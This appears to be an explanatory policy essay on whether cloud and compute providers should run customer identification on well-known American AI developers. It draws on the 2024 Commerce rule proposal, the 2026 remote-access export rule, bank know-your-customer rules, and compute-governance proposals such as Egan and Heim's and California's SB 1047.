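# Do Known Domestic AI Developers Need Screening by Compute Providers?

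## What the US customer identification rule asks of cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their customers, verify the identity of foreign ones, and report to the government when a foreign customer trains a large AI model on their machines. The rule was aimed at customers whose identity is unknown, especially foreign hackers who rent servers anonymously or under false names. The biggest American AI developers, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are already well known and do much of their AI training on their own machines. People take this rule as their starting point but disagree about whether compute providers should screen such companies. Some think no screening is needed, some would screen every large user of compute, and others would have developers report directly to the government.

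### Renting compute and knowing the renter

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from data centers full of specialised chips, and a developer can build its own or rent time on someone else's. The most basic form of renting is Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), in which the provider manages the hardware and the customer gets processors, storage and a network connection and chooses the software. The Department of Commerce (2024) defined IaaS along these lines in its proposed rule, broadly enough to include free trials, whole physical servers rented to one customer, and portions of a server that many customers share.

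Know-your-customer (KYC) practice comes from banking. A bank identifies the person opening an account, judges how risky the business looks, and then watches the account for transactions that make no sense. The Commerce Department proposed a narrower requirement for cloud providers, called a customer identification program (CIP). A CIP is a written procedure for collecting customers' details and verifying the identities of foreign customers.

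Arguments about KYC for compute often conflate three activities that a provider can do separately. Identity verification establishes that a customer is who it claims to be. Usage records show how much compute an account used, when, and who used it. Monitoring means watching what happens on the machines for signs of misuse, such as attack traffic or an unexplained training run. A provider can verify a customer's identity without keeping a useful log of what it ran, or log every hour of chip time on an account whose owner used a forged passport.

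The 2024 proposal is mostly about identity. It would require providers to record customers' identity details and how they checked them. Providers would also log the internet addresses from which a foreign customer reaches or administers the account, with dates and times, which the Commerce Department wanted as continuing evidence of who controls the account. None of these records would show how much computing the customer did. Providers would have to describe to the department the tools they use to detect malicious activity and large training runs, but the identification program sets no minimum standard for those tools.

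### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

In Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, President Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records on them. He also authorised the Secretary to restrict cloud access for foreign persons, or for whole foreign jurisdictions, with a pattern of using American servers in cyberattacks.

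The preamble to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains the reasons most plainly. This is the notice that eventually carried the proposal, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls. Foreign attackers had used rented American servers to steal trade secrets and sensitive data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure. They can register for a short time, do the damage, and move to replacement servers before investigators arrive with a legal demand. Some of them buy through a foreign reseller, which takes capacity from a US provider and sells it on. The reseller may never have recorded who its own customers were, in which case investigators can't trace the attacker any further.

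Commerce first asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Providers did not collect a uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Most commenters expected the rule to be a burden, and some thought it would fail anyway because a competent attacker knows how to get past an identity check. That objection is serious because the rule is aimed at competent attackers, and the Bureau reported it without really answering it.

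The AI provisions came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to propose that providers report any foreign person who does business with them to train a large AI model that might be useful in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to file the same reports through their US provider. Under Section 4.2(d), US providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers verify foreign customers. Commerce combined the instructions from both orders in a single proposal, published it on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29.

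### What a provider would have to do

A provider would first sort its customers into American and foreign. The preamble and the rule text differ on how much information it must collect to do this. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a minimum set of details to collect from all prospective customers: name, address, means of payment, email, telephone number, and the IP addresses used for access. The rule text requires the full list only for foreign customers and foreign owners. For everyone else, the provider writes its own procedure, which must give it a sound basis for deciding whether the customer is a US person.

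On either reading, once the provider has established that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rest of the identification rule no longer applies to that account, unless the customer later gains a foreign owner or resells capacity to a foreign person.

A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer, or who exercises substantial control over it. Suppose a Delaware company opens an account, and a man living in Moscow owns 30 percent of its shares. The company is a US person because it exists under the laws of a US state, but the provider would still have to collect the shareholder's details and verify his identity. The meaning of "substantial control" is less clear for people who own less than 25 percent, and the Bureau asked commenters for help with it.

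Providers could verify customers' identities through documents, other methods, or both. They would need a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, but could fit their procedures to their own services and risks. Each provider's written program would have to state when, after a failed check, to refuse the account, allow restricted use in the meantime, or close the account. Providers would keep identity records for two years after the account is closed or last used. The Bureau left out national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify.

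An American reseller would count as a provider and have the same duties, though it could adopt its supplier's program by agreement. A US provider would have to ensure that its foreign resellers run the same kind of program, and give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten calendar days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed identified problems, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Every year the provider would certify its own program and those of its foreign resellers, and Commerce could conduct an inspection or request an audit.

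The duty to report training runs depends instead on what a customer does on the machines. A provider that knows of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in a large AI model with dangerous cyber capabilities would have 15 calendar days to report it. "Knows" includes having reason to believe, and officials could infer knowledge from wilful avoidance of the facts. The report would identify the foreign person and give the estimated number of operations in the training run, the start and completion dates, and the type of chip. It would also cover the protection of the trained model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and any cybersecurity or insider incident in the previous four years that led to unauthorised access to weights or source code.

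The proposal does not specify how large a model has to be before any of this applies. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions in later interpretive rules and suggested that one of them might be the amount of compute used in the model's initial training. Providers therefore could not tell from the proposal alone which customers they would have to report.

A provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from the identification duties if it ran an approved program for deterring abuse. The program would have to list warning signs, detect and respond to them, and keep up with new methods of attack, and a board committee or senior manager would have to approve it. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs and weigh the provider's cooperation with law enforcement and its participation in industry data sharing.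 Some commenters had opposed any exemption as contrary to the purpose of the 2021 order. In effect, a provider that monitored its machines well enough would not have to run the formal identity program, but it would still have to file the training-run reports.

Violations would carry a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violators would risk a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers only the core American IaaS providers, and the high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the census, most of which sell no cloud capacity.

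### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

None of these duties was in force in mid-2026, and no sign of a final rule has appeared since. A final rule would sit among the Commerce Department's regulations on the technology supply chain, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved from 15 CFR Part 7 to Part 791. The eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated edition of these regulations, lists four subparts in Part 791 as of July 16, 2026, and none of them concerns cloud customers. The 2024 proposal would have been Subpart D, which now contains rules on connected vehicles.

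Commerce does not appear to have withdrawn the proposal either. The Department's spring 2025 agenda, as listed in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), omits it from the proposed, final and completed stages. One entry concerns cloud computing products and services, but it has a different title and looks like a separate project. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 lists three main actions for the Bureau, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later agenda, does not include the proposal in its lists of withdrawn rules, short-term work or long-term work, but it covers only trade-related rules and may have gaps.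 The proposal is most likely formally pending and dormant.

One of the two presidential orders behind the proposed rule has since been revoked. President Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. His notice of March 24, 2026 on the continuing cyber emergency, in the Federal Register (2026), records that revocation and still lists his own Order 13984 among the steps in force against the emergency. The instruction to verify foreign cloud customers therefore still stands, but the instructions on training-run reports and on verification by foreign resellers lapsed with the revoked order, which contained them in section 4.2(c) and (d). Both requirements remain in the 2024 draft, though no presidential order now tells Commerce to make them law. If Commerce revived the proposal, the identity checks would be easy to keep, but the training-run reports, the only part that dealt with AI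 training as such, would need a new justification.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Commerce has meanwhile addressed rented compute through a separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which means it became binding before the public could comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using the same chips remotely in a third country's data center.

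According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Compute is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance.

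Total processing performance is the export rules' measure of chip speed. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total of roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of the leading developers. Data centers that share resources and balance their loads as one system count together, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the threshold. Operators that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

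The export rule does require data centers and chip exporters to look into their customers, including direct or indirect ownership from the embargoed countries. But it is an export control, not a customer identification program, and the two cover different customers. Under the 2024 proposal, a Shenzhen company that rents fifty servers in Virginia would be a foreign customer whose identity the provider must verify. The export rule does not apply to that rental because it concerns data centers overseas. If the same company rented two thousand H100s from a Malaysian operator that is neither a US provider nor a US provider's reseller, the 2024 proposal would not apply, but the export rule would bar anyone from knowingly supplying the chips without a licence.

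Easier treatment also depends on where a company is headquartered. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a raised risk of diversion. It lifts that requirement for companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter files certain reports. A Google data center in Singapore can qualify solely because Google is headquartered in the United States.

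### Four companies and three ways to get compute

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each run a large cloud business and develop AI models, so they both provide and use compute. Meta also develops AI models, but it has built its data centers mainly for its own products. The usefulness of a customer check on companies like these would depend on where their compute comes from.

A developer may rent computing power from a cloud or data center company that has no stake in the developer's success. The 2024 proposal best fits this arrangement, which has two parties, a contract and an account. Even here, it can be hard to identify the provider. In one of the Department of Commerce's examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building. The company that trains the model must report, but the building's owner does not have to.

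A developer may also get its compute from a closely tied partner. Microsoft has been both an investor in OpenAI and its cloud supplier, and Amazon and Google have had the same two roles with Anthropic. In another of the Department's examples, a US company buys a share of a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the credits will go towards training a large model of the kind in question. A supplier that invests in its customer knows it far better than one that only rents out compute, and has a financial stake in the customer's training run.

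The third arrangement is in-house compute, where the developer's AI teams use the company's own machines. Under the 2024 text, a customer is someone who contracts with a provider to open or maintain an account. When Google's researchers reserve time on Google's chips, it is hard to identify anyone who meets that definition.

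## The case that known domestic developers need no screening

The case for excusing known domestic developers from screening starts with the purpose of an identity check, which is to establish who a customer is. A compute provider may need that information about a stranger with a prepaid card and a throwaway email address, but it already knows who Microsoft is. The text of the 2024 proposal gives this argument considerable support.

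### What the checks were meant to find

The attackers the Commerce Department had in mind depend on staying anonymous. An investigator with a court order for Meta's records already knows where to send it, and Meta can't quickly switch to a new name and rent compute again.

The Bureau of Industry and Security opens the rule text with three purposes: to have providers keep records on accounts in which foreign persons have an interest, to prevent foreign persons from using American cloud services for cyberattacks, and to safeguard national security. The third could justify almost any requirement, but the operative sections serve the first two. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) likewise calls the prevention of foreign misuse the overarching purpose of the identification program.

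Because the 2021 order concerned foreign attackers, the Bureau also proposed in the preamble that providers need not verify customers' identity for accounts opened by US persons or on their behalf. Along with this waiver, it asked for comments on whether providers should have to securely delete data about accounts that only US persons own and can access. The Bureau would probably not have asked this if it wanted a register of large domestic compute users.

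The rule text is stricter than the preamble. Before excluding an account from the program, the provider must use reasonable diligence to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. Some check of this kind is unavoidable, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the program by falsely claiming to be a US person.

Meta's fame doesn't help a provider confirm that the person filling in the form works there. Impersonation is a worry when someone opens a small account with a corporate-looking email address, but not a serious one when executives spend several months negotiating a contract worth billions. The defensible version of the position is therefore that a provider should confirm it is dealing with Meta and do no further screening.

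### Three cases under the proposed text

Whether the identification duties apply depends on four things: a product offered to a consumer, an account, a customer and a foreign person. The Bureau defined an account as a formal business relationship to supply IaaS in which the parties' transactions are recorded. The customer is whoever contracts for the account. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

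When Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no IaaS product in the proposal's sense. In the preamble, the Bureau described IaaS as an arrangement in which the consumer contracts with a third party for access to hardware, and Google is not a third party to itself. Google's internal records might look a little like an account, since a research team requests capacity and a system logs the booking, perhaps with a charge to the team's budget, but they don't create a business relationship because only one company is involved.

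Google's model-training team could not be a foreign customer of Google, even though the proposal defines "entity" to include a group or subgroup. The team might count as an entity, but it could not sign a contract with the company it belongs to. Even if it could, Google is an American company, so the customer would not be a foreign person. Individual engineers don't make the customer foreign either. A Brazilian researcher in California counts as a US person because of where she is. A colleague in Zurich may not, but he neither holds the account nor owns the company.

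**Meta rents from another American cloud company.** In this case there is a product, an account and a customer, but no foreign person, because Meta is an American corporation. The person with the clearest control over it is its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, an American citizen who holds most of the shareholder votes. Once the provider has established this, the identification program no longer applies to the account.

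The meaning of "substantial control" is unsettled. If it covered a single board member who is a foreign citizen living abroad, the provider would have to collect that member's details and verify their identity. This would bring one of the best-known companies in the world into the program, and the provider would learn almost nothing useful.

The separate duty to report training runs would not apply either, as long as Meta trains its own models for its own use. It could apply if Meta used the rented machines to train a model for a foreign client, because it covers transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person.

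**A London research unit uses its American parent's machines.** Commerce never ruled on this case, and none of the Bureau's four examples of reportable transactions involves a parent and its subsidiary. The analysis below is one reading of the definitions.

Whether the unit is a US person depends on its legal form. If it is a branch of the American company, it is a US person, because the definition includes foreign branches, and the result is the same as for Google's own researchers. If it is a separate company under English law, it is a foreign person, even though its owner is American.

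The other elements are then less secure than in Google's case. A parent and a subsidiary are separate legal persons, and corporate groups often put internal services under written agreements and record the charges for tax purposes. These agreements somewhat resemble contracts, and the records of charges somewhat resemble accounts. But "offered to a consumer" most naturally describes something for sale, and few people would say that a parent offers its subsidiary a product when it lets the subsidiary use the data center. The narrow reading seems better for the identity rules, if only because a company gains nothing by verifying its own subsidiary's identity.

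However, the Bureau treated parent and subsidiary as separate when deciding which providers owe the duties. Some commenters had worried that Commerce would treat the foreign subsidiaries of American companies as US providers, and the Bureau made clear that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider is not one. It would be odd, though not impossible, to treat parent and subsidiary as one when deciding who the customer is.

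This could matter for the training-run report. That duty depends on a transaction, which the Bureau defined as any transfer of value, and it requires no account. If the English company trained a large model with dangerous cyber capabilities on its parent's machines, the parent might have to report the run to Commerce. But the duty falls only on a US person that offers IaaS products. Google would qualify because it sells cloud services, but a parent that sells no cloud capacity would not have to report the same run. That difference looks like an accident of drafting. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a whole type of account from the identification duties, which would be an obvious way to deal with affiliates, but the exemption would not cover training-run reports.

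### How far the emergency-powers law reaches

The developers' lawyers could also argue that the law behind the proposal would not have let Commerce write much more.

That law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) explains that, to use it, the President must identify an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from outside the United States and declare a national emergency. He may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit various dealings with property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

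If Meta rents chips from an American provider to train its own model, it is hard to find either the foreign threat or the foreign interest that emergency powers require. A government lawyer might answer that foreigners own shares in Meta, but by that reasoning emergency powers would cover nearly everything a large listed company does.

IEEPA can still burden American companies, which limits this argument. The 2024 proposal places its main duties on American cloud providers, and the connection to the statute is their foreign customers. Providers may also have to question Americans to identify those foreign customers, and a court would probably accept that as part of the search. A duty to keep screening a customer after the provider has established that it is American would be much harder to defend. The government would need other authority for that, either a new act of Congress or an existing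 statute that applies domestically.

The Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources* (February 20, 2026) that IEEPA does not allow the President to impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to delegate that power. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the holding as an interpretation of the phrase "regulate . . . importation". The cloud proposal imposes no tax and does not rely on the word "importation", so the legal basis for its checks on foreign customers is about as strong as it was before the ruling.

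Extending the checks to domestic companies has become somewhat riskier legally. The U.S. Supreme Court, explaining why tariffs do not belong among the powers Congress listed, described those powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Meta is neither a foreign actor nor engaged in foreign commerce when it trains its own model on rented machines in Ohio. The Court was making an argument about tariffs, not ruling on domestic companies, but any company challenging a domestic screening rule would quote that sentence.

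Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read ambiguous wording as granting powers of great economic or political importance. He saw no exception for emergency statutes. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough. It is unclear whether compulsory screening of American AI developers would count as a major question, but the amounts of money involved make it plausible.

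The legal argument is separate from whether screening would be a good idea, so someone who accepts all of it can still ask Congress to require screening.

### Banks do not identify everyone either

The proposal borrowed much of its vocabulary from banking. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, compare its duties to those in the financial industry. Banks have to check their customers, but the banking rules have exclusions that fit large, known domestic developers fairly well. The comparison therefore supports screening these developers less than it first seems to.

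The Treasury regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* defines "customer" for a bank's identification program. The definition excludes financial institutions supervised by a federal functional regulator, banks supervised by a state bank regulator, and existing account holders whose identity the bank reasonably believes it knows. It also excludes three categories from a separate list of "exempt persons": government departments and agencies, other bodies that exercise governmental authority, and companies listed on the main American stock exchanges.

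So a bank that opens an account for Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, which are all listed, does not have to put the company through its identification program. Google is different because the listed company is its parent, Alphabet. As America's Credit Unions' *CTR Exemptions* shows, American subsidiaries at least 51 percent owned by a listed company are a separate, fifth item on the list, and the identification rule exempts only items two to four. Read literally, the rule requires a bank to identify Google but not Alphabet, unless Google already has an account there. The separate rule on beneficial owners, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), excludes these subsidiaries, as well as companies whose securities are registered under the Securities Exchange Act.

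The companies exempt from the check under these provisions are mostly ones that a regulator already supervises or that must publish information about themselves. A privately held developer is not exempt when it opens its first account, however well known it is.

The exclusion for listed companies also covers only their domestic operations. When the regulators adopted the identification rule, they explained that a bank must still identify a listed company's foreign offices, affiliates and subsidiaries when they open new accounts. A London subsidiary of an American developer would therefore have to identify itself to an American bank. Read literally, the cloud proposal would treat the subsidiary in much the same way.

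Bank practice therefore offers no precedent for verifying Meta's identity. The list of exempt persons exists mainly to spare banks from filing the usual reports on these customers' large cash transactions, according to the eCFR section that contains it. A listed company is thus exempt from one routine report on its activity as well as from the identity check.

Banks must still monitor exempt customers. Under the bank regulations in the eCFR, a bank's anti-money-laundering program must include "ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions". FFIEC's manual for bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, adds that for two kinds of exempt customer, non-listed businesses and payroll customers, the bank must review each year how its monitoring system for suspicious activity applies to each account. Even a bank that never asked Meta for documents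 must watch for unexplained transfers out of Meta's account.

Commerce drew a similar line in the November 2026 export rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule exempts qualifying users headquartered in America from a licence requirement but still requires exporters to report on the transactions. A Singapore company owned by Google can count as American under this rule, although the 2024 proposal would class it as a foreign person. The precedent only partly helps the developers, because Commerce still requires information about where the chips went.

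### Cost, privacy and effectiveness

The comments Commerce received in 2021 give some idea of the objections it would face if it dropped the waiver and required providers to verify American customers too. But those comments mostly concern hackers, and they date from two years before anyone added AI training to the plan.

The most common objection was cost. The Bureau later estimated that the industry would spend about 245,000 hours building its first identification programs and another 84,000 hours a year updating and certifying them. Dealing with foreign resellers and customers would take a further 127,000 hours. Each identity check, including record-keeping, would take an employee about 20 minutes. These estimates are for a rule that spares most American accounts. Gibson Dunn adds that the rule requires more detail than the customer checks that the export-control and sanctions authorities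 currently outline.

Twenty minutes of screening is negligible for a provider about to rent Meta a data center, so the cost objection is weak when applied to known developers alone. It is stronger against a rule that covers all customers, because that rule would add 20 minutes for every small business and hobbyist renting a server. The expense would fall largely on known developers that are also providers. The Bureau's assessment is that four large providers dominate the IaaS market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are surely among them.

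Comments on privacy were mixed. Some commenters wanted assurance that providers could handle customers' data in line with the European Union's data protection regulation and California's privacy act, and others worried about complicating negotiations on data flows between countries. But many wanted rules that would help police obtain domain-registration data, which had become harder to get since the European regulation took effect. The Bureau replied that the information it wanted was either not protected or covered by an exemption.

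For a customer like Meta, an identity check would collect personal data on only a few officers and account administrators. The company would probably worry more about commercial secrets, such as how much compute it uses and when. Those appear in usage records, which an identity check would not collect.

One objection to screening is that skilled attackers would get around the checks. A well-known company such as Meta has no reason to evade a check, but it would pass, and the provider would learn nothing new. Together, these points weaken the case for universal verification, because the customers most worth finding are the most likely to evade it and checks on the best-known ones would reveal nothing. This is a stronger argument than cost or privacy, and it applies most directly to the largest companies.

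Still, according to the Bureau, commenters generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, including Americans. Their doubts were more about the cost and whether it would work.

### What the argument does not touch

The case is sound, but it covers only the developer's identity. Public records show who Google is, where its offices are and who controls it, but not how many chips it used last spring, for which model, or on whose authority.

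The 2024 proposal itself separates identity information from technical information, since the details it calls for about a foreign customer's training run could not come from a passport or company register. Training can also be recorded when there is no customer. When Google's researchers train a model on Google's chips, nobody opens an account, but the software that schedules the work has to assign each job to particular machines and can log those assignments.

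Excusing known developers from usage records as well therefore requires a different argument. The records might be useless to the government, the government might be able to get the same facts more easily elsewhere, or the records might be too dangerous to collect in one place. Any of these might be right, but being well known, as Google is, doesn't support any of them.

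## The case for covering every large user of compute

Supporters of wider coverage start by noting that no one can tell from a company's name how much compute it used, for which model, or when. The most capable AI models take enormous amounts of compute to train, and supporters expect new dangers to appear in those models first, so they want a record of anyone who uses that much. In the broadest version of the proposal, providers would keep and check records on every user above a threshold, including Americans, and companies that train on their own machines would keep equivalent records on themselves.

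Most of this thinking dates from 2023 and 2024. Later proposals have borrowed the customer checks and mostly dropped the domestic customers.

### Microsoft's licensed data centers

Microsoft, one of the companies that such a scheme would cover, was among the first to propose it. In May 2023, its *Governing AI* (2023) called for one licence for developing or deploying highly capable models and another for operating the data centers behind them. To get a licence, a data center operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security, safety design and possibly export compliance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted a new government agency to run the regime, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023).

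Microsoft applied the KYC principle to both developers and data center operators. Developers would have to "know the cloud", meaning they could use only licensed data centers. Operators would have to know their customers in some cases, such as sensitive uses, though Microsoft left open who would collect which details. Microsoft also suggested that operators might report to a regulator any use of compute large enough to look like a big training run.

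None of this depends on the customer's nationality. A developer could still build its own cloud if it met the same standards, so the licence would have covered Google's in-house compute without treating Google as its own customer. Microsoft had a commercial interest, since it sells compute and licensing tends to burden smaller rivals more. But the regime would also have applied to Microsoft's own facilities, including the supercomputer in Iowa it had built for OpenAI.

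### Egan and Heim's threshold

Egan and Heim (2023) set out the detailed version of this case in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford.

The government would first set a threshold, measured in the total number of operations a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train. Officials and industry would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out a customer's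 total without looking at its code or data.

The provider would then watch for customers approaching the threshold, with warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. Orders for thousands of chips also usually go through a sales team, which gives the provider notice.

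The check would go well beyond the one in the 2024 Commerce proposal. The customer would supply its incorporation papers, tax number, and lists of directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers, which Commerce later left out. The customer would also explain in general terms what the compute was for and name anyone it sublet to. The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it would run finished models but now seemed to be training one. An American company would stay covered for as long as it used that much compute, whereas under the Commerce proposal it would drop out after proving its ownership.

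Officials would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report only the customers who matched one. Most of the suggested warning signs involve foreign ties: a place on a sanctions list or on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of parties that need a licence for controlled American goods), directors with links to a country of concern, or large data flows to and from one. Wherever a company came from, an unclear source of funding would also count, as would a request for far more compute than the leading models of the time usually need.

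That last sign matters most for known domestic developers. An American company about to train the largest model yet could match it, and the government would then learn of the order before the model existed. Meta's more ordinary training runs probably wouldn't trigger a report, but the provider would keep records of them in case someone asked.

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Department of Commerce to run the scheme, with the power to make a provider pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules. They also wanted substantial fines, noting that American banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

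They gave several reasons for including domestic customers. The government would learn who was working at the frontier, though this is a weak reason for covering Google or Meta. It could also check whether leading companies were keeping the voluntary safety promises they made to the White House in 2023, and it would have a checkpoint ready if Congress later regulated models by the compute used to train them. The last two reasons apply to famous companies as much as to unknown ones.

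Egan and Heim were tentative about covering in-house compute. They defined "compute provider" loosely enough that it could include in-house compute, and wrote that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal AI use in line with the scheme. They added that the question needed further research with the providers themselves, and that the President would probably have to grant Commerce extra authority. They did not work out who inside the company would keep the records or who would check them. Most of the identity form would also be unnecessary, since a company such as Google already has its own incorporation papers, so the scheme would mainly require a record of usage and its stated purpose.

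Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) described a different division of work in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to Commerce on export controls. They treated two duties in President Biden's Order 14110 as the basis of a KYC scheme in which providers would identify foreign customers and domestic developers would report on themselves. The comment shows how easily a scheme can require providers to identify foreign customers without requiring them to keep records on Americans. It doesn't show that Heim and Egan had given up on provider records for Americans, because it answered a question about foreign access.

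### Checking what developers report

Executive Order 14110 required domestic developers to tell Commerce about their large training runs but set out no way to check what they reported. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that compute providers do the checking.

They described four roles for a provider. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used its machines and how much. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are who they say they are and whether their use matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

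The paper makes a useful distinction between record keeping and verification. A provider can keep records without studying them, and it already collects much of the data for billing. Verification means acting on the data, and its difficulty depends on what the provider is trying to verify. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could feasibly estimate how much compute a customer had used, but could not yet confirm which training data it had used, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without seeing its code or data.

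Their proposal would extend KYC to domestic developers of frontier models so that the provider's information could be used to check the developer's own reports. Suppose the law requires a developer to report any training run above a certain size. The developer says it used its rented chips to train several small models, none large enough to report. The provider compares that account with how the machines ran and flags any mismatch for investigation. The provider could also refuse to release the machines for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. To limit exposure of business secrets, the provider might report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

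The objection that everyone already knows who Meta is doesn't apply here, because the provider would be checking Meta's account of its training rather than its identity.

Heim and colleagues also took a stricter position on in-house compute than Egan and Heim had. They wrote that a large technology company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They named Meta as a company that mainly supplies compute to itself. Without such a rule, a developer that both rents and owns machines could keep a sensitive training run out of the records by moving it to the machines it owns. Companies too small to build data centers could not do this and would carry the whole burden.

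However, the argument for using providers as intermediaries is much weaker when a company supplies its own compute. The paper gives two main reasons for using them: each typically serves several AI companies, so the government has fewer parties to deal with, and each can identify large users by how much compute they use. When a company supplies only itself, the government still has just as many parties to deal with, and the company's records no longer come from a separate firm. Heim and colleagues recognized the danger of false reporting when the provider and developer are the same firm, and called for more outside scrutiny in those cases.

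They also conceded much of the legal argument against extending the checks to American companies. Order 14110 based its domestic reports on the Defense Production Act rather than the emergency-powers act. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information to assess the country's industrial base, but they thought it didn't support a permanent system of reporting and verification. They expected Congress would probably have to legislate, and presented the paper as a conceptual model with parts that still needed work.

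### What California's bill covered

California came closest to requiring these checks by law. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would mainly have set safety duties for developers, but section 22604 would also have placed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some models adapted from them. When a customer used enough compute to train one, the cluster's operator would have had to do the following:

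- record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check before each later use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses and times of access
- hold records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines training or running models under the customer's control

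Analysts at the California State Assembly called these "know your customer" requirements. They applied regardless of nationality, so an American company renting a large cluster would have gone through the same check as a foreign one, although the operator could have accepted corporate contact details instead of a named person's.

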